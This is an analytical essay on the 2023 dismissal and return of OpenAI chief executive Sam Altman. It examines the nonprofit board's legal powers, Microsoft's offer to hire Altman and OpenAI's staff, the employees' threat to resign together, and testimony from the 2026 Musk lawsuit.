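# A Dismissed Executive's Outside Options and the Limits of a Board's Power: OpenAI, Microsoft and Sam Altman

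## The OpenAI board's power to dismiss its chief executive

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT, and Sam Altman is its chief executive. On Friday, November 17, 2023, its board dismissed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to him and his colleagues that weekend, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. Late on November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board that included only one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him.

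Dismissal is the strongest sanction a board has against a chief executive, but it may do little to constrain one who can rebuild the enterprise elsewhere. This mattered at OpenAI because Altman himself had presented the board's right to dismiss him as a safeguard against the reckless development of AI. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023. *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) pairs that remark with a reply from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord: "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad."

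The directors did fire Altman, and other people held his job for four days, so Ord's claim was mistaken if taken literally. But the directors could not make the dismissal last, because of the limits on what the board controlled.

### A nonprofit in charge of a business

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its founding certificate, included in the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that OpenAI filed with California's charity regulator, dedicates the corporation's property to charitable purposes and rules out private gain. The corporation has no stock, so no shareholders can vote the directors out.

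In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said at the time that the nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. It also said that every investor and employee signed an agreement putting OpenAI's Charter, a statement of its principles, ahead of their own financial stake, and that the paperwork opened with a large notice of this.

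The cap still allowed large returns. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote in an internal email in July 2019 that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and doubted that it constrained anyone much. GeekWire found the email among court filings that became public in 2026. So the people who had formally agreed that the mission came first could also make a great deal of money if the business did well, and lose it if the business collapsed.

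OpenAI's nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, which governed the profit-making subsidiary (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). The nonprofit's directors had to put first its mission of safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) that benefits humanity. OpenAI uses AGI to mean highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Most of the directors were supposed to be independent, and the independent directors held no equity. OpenAI described the nonprofit's principal beneficiary as "humanity, not OpenAI investors". This was a mission board, meaning a board whose legal duty is to a stated purpose rather than to investors' returns.

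In an ordinary startup, investors usually take board seats in exchange for their money, and Fan and Nguyen count the hiring and firing of senior managers among the decisions that those seats let them influence. The people who vote to remove a founder are therefore largely the people who will have to fund the company afterward, so they are unlikely to vote for a dismissal if they would refuse to provide that funding.

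OpenAI had deliberately separated control of the company from its funding. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had neither a board seat nor a vote, although its contracts required its approval for steps such as a merger. The board did not consult Microsoft about dismissing Altman. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the decision ten to fifteen minutes before Altman did, in a phone call from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. The structure was meant to work roughly this way, with directors who had no financial stake able to act without asking investors, but it also meant that nobody who controlled the money had agreed to the plan.

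### How four directors could remove Altman

The board had six members in November 2023. Three were OpenAI executives: Altman, Greg Brockman (president and chairman of the board) and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist). The other three came from outside the company. Adam D'Angelo was chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group in Washington. The BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* called the board unusually small for a company reportedly worth $80 billion.

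Sutskever sided with the three outsiders, giving them four of the six votes. Three other directors had resigned earlier, and on a board of nine, four votes would have been one short of a majority.

OpenAI's January 2016 bylaws set out separate procedures for removing a director and for removing an officer such as the chief executive.

Removing a director was the easier of the two. The directors were also the nonprofit's only "members", who hold the votes that shareholders would hold in a for-profit company. Members could remove any director, with or without cause, by signing a written consent, without a meeting or advance notice. The consent needed at least as many signatures as the votes required to pass it at a meeting attended by every member, which meant four of the six members.

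The board could dismiss an officer at any time, with or without cause. But the directors had to act as a board to do so, which was slower. A special meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to every director, including Altman. A decision without a meeting required the written consent of every director, including Altman.

Four directors could get around this by first acting as members to remove Altman and Brockman from the board in writing. They would then be the entire board, and could dismiss Altman as chief executive by unanimous written consent without having warned him. The text allows this, but that doesn't prove the four directors took exactly these steps. They would fit with Brockman losing his board seat that Friday even though the directors wanted him to stay on as president. The 2016 text allows no more than seven directors, so OpenAI must have amended it at some point, and the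 rules on removal may have changed too.

A board's power to dismiss its chief executive is common. The law firm note *Lessons For Founders From Sam Altman’s Short-Lived OpenAI Ouster*, from DarrowEverett, points out that Delaware law by default lets the board, or whoever the bylaws specify, appoint and remove officers. OpenAI was different because no one had authority over its directors. They elected one another, and no investor could call a vote to replace them.

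In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all of its directors, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, reports that this power comes from a special Class N share and that the foundation would keep it if it sold its 26% stake.

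Dismissing the chief executive now requires the votes of two-thirds of the company's nonemployee directors. It used to require only a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (Drecksler, 2026) bases this on the testimony of David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who was a witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Slightly more than a third of the nonemployee directors can therefore keep a chief executive in office. In principle, the Foundation could overcome their opposition by replacing directors first, but many of the same people sit on both boards.

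The higher threshold makes it harder for a divided board to dismiss the chief executive. It would not have prevented Altman's dismissal in 2023, because all three nonemployee directors voted to remove him. A lack of votes was also not why the dismissal was reversed.

### Legal right and enforcement power

A board has the legal right to dismiss an executive if its decision validly ends the executive's appointment. It has enforcement power to the extent that it can, in practice, make an executive worse off for breaching the organisation's commitments. In November 2023 OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive but, as it turned out, very little enforcement power.

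How much an executive loses by being dismissed depends on his outside option, which is the best position he can get elsewhere. He loses a lot if that is a lesser job or early retirement, but relatively little if he can resume the same work the following week with the same colleagues and a richer backer. In that case, most of the damage falls on the organisation that fired him.

Altman's pay arrangements weakened the sanction further. Executives commonly hold unvested equity, a promised ownership stake that they have not yet earned and would normally lose by leaving. Fan and Nguyen note that Altman held no equity in OpenAI directly and had only a small indirect interest through an investment fund. This was meant to keep his judgment free of the profit motive, but it also meant that the board had no large shareholding to take away from him.

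By contrast, many of his employees had unvested equity and were expecting a tender offer, in which investors buy shares or similar interests from a private company's employees. Such a sale may be the employees' only chance to turn their equity into cash. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead one at a valuation of roughly $86 billion, and the dismissal put it in doubt. Equity normally gives staff a reason to stay with their employer. Here it also gave them a reason to want the board's decision reversed, and it could keep them at OpenAI only as long as no one else would compensate them for what they would lose by leaving. Microsoft estimated that matching their pay and unvested equity would cost about $25 billion.

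A dismissal probably depends first on whether the staff stay. Much of an AI company's value is human capital, the skills, knowledge and relationships that leave when people do. The company keeps what it owns, above all its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever holds the weights can run and adapt the model. They are worth a lot on the day of the dismissal, but lose value each month that competitors release something better, unless people remain who can train the next model. Brockman, Jakub Pachocki, who led research, and a handful of others resigned within hours.

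A board also needs a successor whom the staff will follow, and appointing someone does not guarantee that person's loyalty. The four directors chose Murati as interim chief executive and told her the night before they dismissed Altman. By Sunday they had replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, after at least two other candidates had reportedly turned them down. On Monday Murati's name was first on the employees' letter calling on the board to resign.

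OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for compute, the specialised processors and data-centre capacity needed to train and run AI models, and could not easily have gone without it. According to GeekWire, Altman told Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, in January 2023 that ChatGPT had hit its capacity limit at 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. A large part of Microsoft's investment came as cloud computing rather than cash. Fan and Nguyen cite a news report from the weekend of the dismissal that OpenAI had so far received only a fraction of the $10 billion Microsoft had promised that year. Microsoft had yet to provide the rest, and Nadella had been given only ten minutes' warning of the dismissal.

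Customers and other investors matter for the same reason, if less urgently. A business that has built its product on OpenAI's models can start moving to a competitor's when it doubts that OpenAI will still be functioning in a month. Investors can decline to join the next funding round. During the crisis, Confino (2023) noted in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that the board didn't need its investors' permission to fire Altman, but that investors could respond by withholding money or, in Microsoft's case, compute.

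None of these people had to break a rule to defeat the board. Employees may resign, candidates may decline a job, and investors may withhold funding within the limits of their contracts. The bylaws gave the four directors authority over Altman's position, but no power to prevent others from taking these steps after his dismissal.

The board's formal authority could again exceed its practical power under today's rules. The Foundation's safety committee now has explicit authority to halt a model's release, but Stokel-Walker distinguishes between having a legal right to intervene and actually intervening. Similarly, Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) said that the nonprofit board could in theory remove Altman again but was very unlikely to do so.

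Writers who agree that the board lacked enforcement power disagree about who took it away. Verfassungsblog (2026) attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft, though it slightly overstates the outcome by saying the board had to resign, since D'Angelo stayed. Stokel-Walker attributes the reversal to an employee revolt and investor pressure. The two explanations are hard to separate because the employees were threatening to go to Microsoft.

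## Microsoft's offer to Altman and the OpenAI staff

Microsoft executives discussed a plan with Altman in private texts on Saturday, Nadella announced part of it late on Sunday, and by Tuesday the offer covered anyone at OpenAI who wanted to leave. The private discussions became public in 2026 through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who accused it, Altman and Microsoft of betraying its charitable purpose. The court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence in January, and Nadella testified before a jury in Oakland, California, on May 11. Musk lost the case, KQED reported.

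Nadella's testimony calls for some caution because Musk had accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI breach a charitable trust, which gave Nadella a reason to present the offer as self-defence. The texts and posts from November 2023 are better evidence of Nadella's aims because they predate Musk's lawsuit, which he filed in February 2024.

### From the warning to Microsoft RAI Inc.

The board told Altman of his dismissal at noon Pacific time on Friday, November 17, and published its announcement immediately. Murati had called Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, minutes earlier. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that "Mira sounded like she had been run over by a truck," in an email that GeekWire found among the exhibits.

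Nadella at first publicly supported OpenAI under its new chief executive. On Friday, Nadella (2023) said in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that Microsoft remained committed to the partnership "and to Mira and the team". The statement, which did not mention Altman, added that Microsoft's long-term agreement with OpenAI gave it "full access to everything we need".

In private, Nadella was trying to find out what Altman had done. According to The American Bazaar, he testified that he first wanted to know whether the board had found fraud, a security risk or other serious misconduct, and that the directors never gave him a clear explanation. Scott thought he knew the reason for the firing, and told colleagues in an email that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss". Internal Tech Emails (2026) dates the email to 7:31 on Sunday morning.

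The directors' silence probably made it easier for Microsoft to hire Altman. A large public company would hesitate to employ someone whose last board had accused him of fraud. The board's phrase "not consistently candid" was vague enough for Nadella to suspect jealousy or a misunderstanding, as he later told the court.

At 7:42 on Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman to ask whether he was free to talk. Altman replied that he was on a call with the board. Nadella asked him to call when he was done, saying he had "one idea."

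He didn't say what the idea was, but it was probably the plan that Microsoft's lawyers had ready that evening. At 8:25 p.m., about 32 hours after the dismissal, Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. Microsoft had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (short for "responsible artificial intelligence"), and could file them when the Washington Secretary of State's office opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft would then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed", and Altman answered "kk".

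On Saturday night, Microsoft had still not filed the documents to create the subsidiary. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* says Microsoft had established it by the morning after the dismissal, but that is too early. Smith also made the plan conditional, writing that Microsoft was "ready to go if that's the direction we need to head".

Scott wrote that weekend, before Microsoft had announced anything, that a "whole horde" of OpenAI employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to say they would resign. Microsoft's offer therefore did not start the talk of resignations, though it may have changed how many employees were willing to go through with it.

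### The announcement on Sunday night

According to Fortune (2023), Microsoft was still working late on Sunday to get Altman and Brockman back into OpenAI. But the board confirmed that Altman would not return, and it appointed Shear. Nadella then announced that he was hiring Altman. *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) puts the announcement at around 3 a.m. Eastern time on Monday, or midnight Pacific time, which is why some accounts date it to November 19 and others to November 20.

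Nadella wrote that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead "a new advanced AI research team", and that Microsoft would move quickly to give them the resources they needed. He didn't say how many colleagues Microsoft would take, or on what terms. In the same post he said Microsoft was still committed to OpenAI, which had just dismissed Altman, and looked forward to getting to know Shear.

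In a separate post to Altman, Nadella pointed to the founders of GitHub, Mojang Studios and LinkedIn, Fortune reported. Microsoft had bought all three companies, and the comparison suggested that Altman would run something close to his own company inside Microsoft. Altman replied, "The mission continues."

Altman seems to have accepted. He wrote two days later that he had "decided to join msft on sun evening" because it was clearly the best path for him and the team. But by Monday Nadella was treating the question as open again. He told CNBC (2023) that he wanted to keep working with OpenAI, that this depended on its people either staying there or coming to Microsoft, and that he was "open to both options". He would not confirm that Altman and Brockman were joining Microsoft, but he said something in OpenAI's governance had to change.

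Someone who uses one employer's offer to bargain with another normally risks losing the offer if he takes too long or appears to prefer the other job. But Nadella had said on television that he could accept Altman's return to OpenAI, so Altman could keep negotiating with the board without endangering Microsoft's offer.

### From two executives to the whole staff

Early on Monday Murati, whom the board had just replaced as interim chief executive, texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign". When Scott asked, "For real this time?", she replied that it seemed so, The Verge (2026) reported. The directors held out until Tuesday night, but the exchange shows that Microsoft was getting news of the negotiations from inside OpenAI while its own offer was open.

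On Monday more than 600 employees signed the letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. On Tuesday, November 21, Scott replied on X, telling his "partners at OpenAI" that he had seen their petition and that, if needed, "you have a role at Microsoft that matches your compensation". Microsoft's public offer, which had first covered two named executives and an unspecified number of colleagues, now extended to a staff of about 700. Microsoft had become a destination firm, a company ready to hire both a dismissed executive and the people who wanted to follow him.

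Scott's post came after most of the signatures. The employees who signed on Monday were relying on Nadella's announcement and whatever Microsoft had told them privately. Scott's post added a public commitment from a named executive, with a minimum level of pay.

CNBC could not establish whether the jobs offered in Scott's post depended on Altman himself moving to Microsoft, and Scott did not answer its questions. He also didn't say whether "compensation" included equity. For employees waiting to sell their equity in the tender offer, a job that matched only their salary would have been a bad deal.

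### What the offer would have cost

Private messages suggest that Microsoft was at least considering paying for the equity too. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, texted Altman and Nadella an estimate of the cost. Siegler, in *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*, quotes a report in The Information that dates this exchange to the day before Scott's post, which makes it Monday, November 20.

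Lightcap put the cost of paying employees for their equity at $25 billion without Sutskever's vested shares (those he had already earned) and $29 billion with them, according to Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. These two figures explain why reports of Nadella's evidence differ. Nadella confirmed the estimate of roughly $25 billion in his deposition, while *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that at trial he acknowledged offering up to $29 billion. Siegler doubts that Microsoft would necessarily have hired Sutskever, given his part in the dismissal, although by Monday Sutskever had signed the staff's letter and publicly regretted his vote.

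The $25 billion may have been Microsoft's own calculation, as GeekWire describes it, but it matches Lightcap's figure, and he was better placed to know what OpenAI's employees held. If the number came from him, one of OpenAI's most senior executives told Microsoft what it would cost to hire OpenAI's staff.

Accounts also differ on what the money would have covered. GeekWire mentions pay and unvested equity. Lightcap wrote about paying people for their equity. His higher figure included Sutskever's vested equity, so he was probably also counting what other employees had already earned. Siegler points out that OpenAI's employees and investors held rights to a portion of its future profits, not shares.

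Spread over about 700 employees, $25 billion comes to roughly $36 million each. Sutskever's $4 billion suggests that OpenAI had distributed these stakes very unevenly, so the average is a poor guide to what a typical employee held. The total was nearly double the $13 billion that Microsoft had committed to OpenAI since 2019. The tender offer under way that month valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and at that price the employees' stakes came to a little under 30% of the company. Siegler's conclusion that Microsoft would have been paying close to the price of the entire company relies on a valuation of $29 billion.

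Microsoft could have ended up paying more. Altman had no direct equity for it to match, so it might have had to reward him some other way. Siegler also expects that Microsoft would have paid OpenAI's other investors something to avoid a lawsuit. It could have paid less if some of the staff had stayed at OpenAI or settled for less than the full value of their stakes.

Atkins's word "offered" is a little strong, because Lightcap's texts contained an estimate and no Microsoft executive publicly promised the staff $25 billion or any other sum. Microsoft's most specific public commitment was Scott's promise to match their compensation.

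### Nadella's reasons

Nadella has given several reasons for the offer, and some are more convincing than others.

Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella testified that he tried to assure customers that their services would continue, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Microsoft used OpenAI's models in its own software and sold access to them through Azure, its cloud computing business, so a collapse at OpenAI would have worried many companies that had never dealt with OpenAI directly.

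His public comments from 2023 support this. Both of his statements that weekend mentioned customers, and he told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft was below, above and around OpenAI. Field and Lopatto (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, report how he explained the remark at trial. "Below" meant computing power, "above" meant products such as Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and "around" meant the interface through which other software uses the models. He said he was answering people who feared that everything would crumble if OpenAI disappeared.

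Concern for customers explains these reassurances better than it explains the job offers. Nadella had already said on Friday that Microsoft had access to everything it needed for its plans. If so, Microsoft could keep its existing products running without hiring anyone from OpenAI, but it needed the researchers to build the next models.

His fear of losing those researchers to a competitor is a more persuasive motive. In his deposition he said the worst outcome would have been if "all these people leave and they go to our competition". At trial he said employees had begun "talking about creating a new company", which he found very concerning. Field and Lopatto quote him as saying he wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology, one way or the other".

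He had good grounds for this. Executives at Salesforce and Nvidia were already trying to recruit OpenAI's staff, according to CRN's *Microsoft Prepared To Poach Hundreds Of OpenAI Employees, CTO Says*. Siegler, citing testimony and messages from the lawsuit, reports that the leaders of Google and Meta had been calling Altman and Brockman. The investor Vinod Khosla posted on Sunday night that he was prepared to fund a new company led by the two men, Shontell reported. Altman therefore probably had several outside options that weekend, and Microsoft was competing with other companies and investors as well as with OpenAI's board.

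Nadella also said in his deposition that, "in a world of bad choices", hiring the team "was definitely not my preferred thing". His account is supported by Shontell's assessment on Monday that the hiring was not a complete win for Microsoft, which would have to build a new research organisation while possibly still owing billions to OpenAI. Microsoft could also lose part of its existing investment as Altman's supporters left OpenAI.

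Microsoft also had its shareholders to consider. Nadella made the announcement a few hours before the stock market opened on Monday, and Fortune wrote that this had probably protected Microsoft's share price.

One of Nadella's explanations is hard to accept as it stands. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, quotes him as saying that he wanted to help "the OpenAI Board get control of their own employees". Offering jobs to everyone who resigns does not usually give an employer more control over its staff. Microsoft's offer could have had that effect only if the board responded by bringing Altman back. Atkins reported that Nadella denied at trial that he had demanded Altman's return. Microsoft does seem to have worked for it until late on Sunday, but it could have argued for his return without demanding it.

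### Toner's account of the offer's effect

Helen Toner, one of the four directors, testified before the jury in the week before Nadella appeared. She said that Microsoft's offer to hire Altman, Brockman and everyone else at OpenAI "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. She said Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility" of the staff's threats to quit together and gave Altman much more leverage to demand his job back, because his return would prevent the company from falling apart.

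One of the two problems Toner was describing for the board was that the staff now had a credible threat, meaning one the other side believes would be carried out. With jobs waiting at matching pay, employees would lose much less by resigning.

The other problem concerned the mission. If the directors refused to back down and the staff left, the nonprofit would still control OpenAI, but the people capable of building advanced AI would be working at Microsoft, where the nonprofit's board, with its duty to humanity, would have no say. Directors who cared only about the mission could conclude that keeping the team under a weakened nonprofit was better than losing it. Toner didn't give this reasoning in the testimony that Luciano-Adams quotes, but it is the most natural reading of her reference to the mission.

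Murati's texts fit this account. According to The Verge, she told Altman during the crisis that sending the directors the employees' letter "wouldn't matter", because they "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want him in charge of AGI. This was only Murati's impression, and by then she was working for Altman's return. But if she was even partly right, the directors had been prepared to lose much of the staff, and it took more than the threat of resignations to change their minds.

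Toner testified that the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival AI company, and making Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI. Field and Lopatto quote her as calling this "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

Toner has an interest in how people see these events. She presents the reversal as a considered response to new circumstances, which is more favorable to the board than saying it had failed to plan for an obvious risk. But she also admits that outside pressure influenced her, which makes her testimony more believable.

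Her account is also compatible with Nadella's, because he was describing his aim and she was describing how the offer affected the board. He may have wanted only to keep the researchers away from Google, but the directors still had to consider that their staff could leave for Microsoft.

### The terms of Altman's return

On Tuesday morning Altman told Nadella and Scott that he had a "positive update, ish". The parties were discussing a board of five at that point, but they settled on three members: Bret Taylor, a technology executive, as chairman; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, from the old board. Altman would return as chief executive without a seat on the board, and Taylor would handle an investigation into the dismissal.

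During the talks, Altman asked Microsoft's executives about possible directors. Nadella objected to two, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Google and Amazon. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it.

Altman did not get everything he wanted. He lost the board seat he had held before the dismissal, and D'Angelo, who had voted to remove him, would still oversee him. Smith warned him that his future would depend on Summers, presumably because Summers would have the deciding vote if Taylor and D'Angelo disagreed. Altman replied that he would accept the arrangement, writing "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether Microsoft could live with it.

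Altman could have turned these terms down and gone to Microsoft. He accepted them, which suggests that he valued OpenAI well above his outside option. That preference probably helped the directors obtain an investigation and keep him off the board.

The concessions may have been worth less than they appeared. Taylor was to handle the investigation of Altman's dismissal, but McCauley said in her deposition that she had doubted that Taylor could be impartial about Altman, who had earlier proposed him as a director. She recalled that Taylor himself had raised the question of conflicts because he had known Altman for a very long time. Altman regained his board seat in 2024, according to GeekWire.

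The old board used its own formal powers to make the change. Piedmont Exedra reported that its members, including Sutskever, voted to reinstate Altman, and Taylor testified that the outgoing directors had technically appointed the new ones. OpenAI announced the agreement late on November 21, Pacific time. Altman wrote that he was looking forward to returning "with the new board and w satya's support". Nadella called the new board a "first essential step" toward more stable and better-informed governance.

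Microsoft never had to carry out its plan for the OpenAI team. It kept its partnership with OpenAI, and the researchers stayed together without Microsoft having to spend $25 billion on them. The following morning, Meyer (2023) called the outcome "pretty ideal for Microsoft."

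## Why the staff's threat to leave together was believed

Microsoft's offer put pressure on OpenAI's board only if the staff seemed likely to accept it. But an employee who resigned alone would lose her salary, her colleagues and her unvested equity, while OpenAI carried on without her.

She might also have trouble selling the equity she had already earned, because OpenAI could give former employees worse terms in its tender offers. In a 2024 sale, current employees could sell up to $10 million each, but OpenAI assured former employees of only $2 million, Fortune (2024) reported. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, said his exit paperwork made clear he would lose his vested equity unless he signed a promise not to criticise the company. After this policy became public, OpenAI said it would change it. Many employees probably did not know about the policy in November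 2023.

An employee who moves to the same firm as many of her colleagues loses much less than if she left alone, because she still has those colleagues and the work. The loss falls on those who stay, at a company that may be unable to train its next model and whose equity nobody wants to buy. Each employee's best choice therefore depends on what she expects the others to do, which economists call a coordination problem.

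### How a letter could change each person's choice

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an employee values her job at 100 if OpenAI is intact and at 20 if everyone else has left. Leaving alone is worth 40 to her, and leaving with everyone is worth 70. She stays if nobody else is going (100 against 40) and leaves if everyone else is (70 against 20). If these values change linearly with the share of colleagues who go, she should leave once she expects more than about 55% of them to leave.

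Matched pay lowers that tipping point. If it adds 20 to the value of leaving, regardless of how many others go, an employee should leave once she expects more than about 36% of the others to. The dismissal also made staying less attractive, because it endangered the sale of employees' equity even if nobody resigned. If that cut the value of a job at an intact OpenAI from 100 to 80, the tipping point would fall further, to about 22%.

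Real employees would each have a different threshold for leaving, and those with the lowest would go first. Brockman and a few senior researchers resigned on Friday. Efrati reports in *Dozens of Staffers Quit OpenAI After Sutskever Says Altman Won’t Return* that dozens more announced internally on Sunday night that they were quitting, after Sutskever told staff that Altman would not return. But even seventy people would have been less than a tenth of the staff, and their colleagues could still doubt that the rest would follow.

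The letter let employees find out how many others were willing to leave before any of them had to resign. Signatories still had their jobs after signing, so each signature was only weak evidence that the person would really leave. But every new name made it a little safer for the next person to sign, and the board could also see the total rising.

The threat was also more believable because the letter named a destination. People who all want to leave may still go to different companies, and several were recruiting OpenAI's researchers that Monday. A researcher who accepted a job at Salesforce couldn't know whether any of her colleagues would join her. Microsoft was the obvious choice for staff who wanted to stay together, because Altman and Brockman had said they were going there.

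### The letter of November 20

The employees wrote to the board on Monday, the day after it chose Shear over Altman. They demanded that every director resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, and that it reinstate Altman and Brockman. They suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd as the new directors, Mobile World Live reported. Hurd, a former congressman, had previously sat on OpenAI's board.

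The threat was oddly worded. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign from OpenAI" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary, according to the copy quoted in *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit in protest* (Zahn, 2023). Two sentences later they wrote that they "will take this step imminently" unless the board met their demands, but they gave no deadline.

The word "may" in the letter probably made it easier to sign. Someone who disliked the idea of working at Microsoft could sign without promising to go. But the word also gave the directors some reason to doubt the threat.

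The signatories also wrote that Microsoft had "assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees". Nadella had not said this in his announcement, so the employees were making a private assurance public. Microsoft declined to comment on the letter, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil*, and so did not deny the assurance.

Microsoft's promise of jobs for everyone mattered because OpenAI's employees had unequal prospects. A well-known researcher could expect several offers that week, but someone in recruitment or accounts could not, and had more to fear from a collapse. Salesforce's offer to match pay, for example, was mainly for researchers. An offer limited to researchers might have split the staff, but Microsoft's gave nearly everyone somewhere to go.

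An accusation in the letter may have persuaded some people to sign. The signatories said that OpenAI's executives had urged the directors to resign, and that the directors had replied that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This is the employees' account of a private conversation, but anyone who believed it had reason to think their job was in danger even if they stayed out of the dispute.

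Shontell wrote on Monday that she understood one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped draft the staff's letter. The investors stood to lose a lot of money if Altman stayed away. If she was right, the letter was partly an investor's work, though that wouldn't make the signatures insincere.

### How many people signed

Reports of the number of signatures differ mainly because people kept signing throughout Monday. Shontell reported more than 500 in an article published at 8:39 a.m. San Francisco time, less than nine hours after Nadella's announcement. Reuters' *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* (2023) also reported an early count of about 500, plus Murati, Sutskever and Lightcap. Zahn reported nearly 600. Lilian Weng, an OpenAI employee, put the total at about 650, and The Decoder (2023) later updated its report to 730.

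By the end of Monday, November 20, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed the letter, according to people with direct knowledge cited in *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. Some accounts give 745, but 747 is the best figure available because it comes with both a time and a total. The Associated Press, in a report carried by the Inquirer, could not confirm that every signature came from an OpenAI employee, although a company spokesperson confirmed that the board had received the letter.

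Murati's signature was awkward for the directors because they had made her interim chief executive three days earlier. According to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, she had told a board member on Sunday night that she planned to bring Altman and Brockman back. The directors appointed Shear instead.

Sutskever's signature probably hurt the board more. He had voted for the dismissal and was now demanding that the whole board resign, himself included. That left three directors defending the decision, none of whom worked at OpenAI. As chief scientist, Sutskever was also the most obvious person to rebuild the research team if everyone else left, and once he had signed, it was hard to see who would do it.

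### Why they signed

The employees had several motives, and a signature doesn't reveal which of them mattered most to the person who gave it.

Loyalty to Altman was one reason to believe the threat. On Saturday night, before Microsoft had announced anything, most of OpenAI's employees publicly supported Altman and Brockman, according to SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team*. The people who resigned before the letter are better evidence of loyalty, because they gave up their jobs. But many employees who posted that weekend used the same sentence, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which is as much about their colleagues as about Altman.

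In testimony played at Musk's trial, Murati said that Altman had been "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her, but that she still wanted him to remain chief executive. She explained that OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

Money is the easiest motive to document. OpenAI's employees held profit units, which are rights to future profits. The Information reported that an earlier tender offer, made when the company had about 400 employees, priced these units at a valuation of roughly $27 billion. At the $86 billion valuation of November 2023, each unit would have been worth about three times as much.

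Salaries were high, but equity mattered more. Base pay typically started at $300,000, with equity worth $2 million over four years, according to Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, an account of Business Insider's interviews with current and former staff. That equity comes to $500,000 a year before any increase in its value.

Employees could see the sale become more or less likely as Altman's prospects changed. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell had told The Information that they expected no sale, or one at a lower price. That night the sale seemed safe again because staff were working to bring Altman back. On Monday, with Shear in charge, Shontell called it "as good as dead" without Altman. The investors had not yet wired the money. After Altman returned, The Information reported that the sale was back on track, with Thrive Capital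 and others due to buy up to $1 billion of equity and possibly more.

The tender offer was only a small part of what the employees stood to lose. Lightcap estimated that same week that the staff's equity was worth $25 billion, about 25 times the planned purchase. Most of that wealth would have remained in OpenAI after the sale and depended on the company's survival. Private trades had recently valued OpenAI at more than $100 billion, but the South China Morning Post reported that this market dried up on the day of the dismissal. Some investors were also considering writing their holdings down to zero, apparently to put pressure on the board.

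One employee told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake", as quoted in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* similarly argues that the vast majority of staff preferred to work at a more traditional startup, partly because it would make their equity worth millions.

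The financial motive explains why employees wanted Altman back at OpenAI, but not why they would want to follow him to Microsoft. The mass departure they threatened would have ended the tender offer and left their profit units close to worthless, so they would have lost much of their wealth unless Microsoft replaced it.
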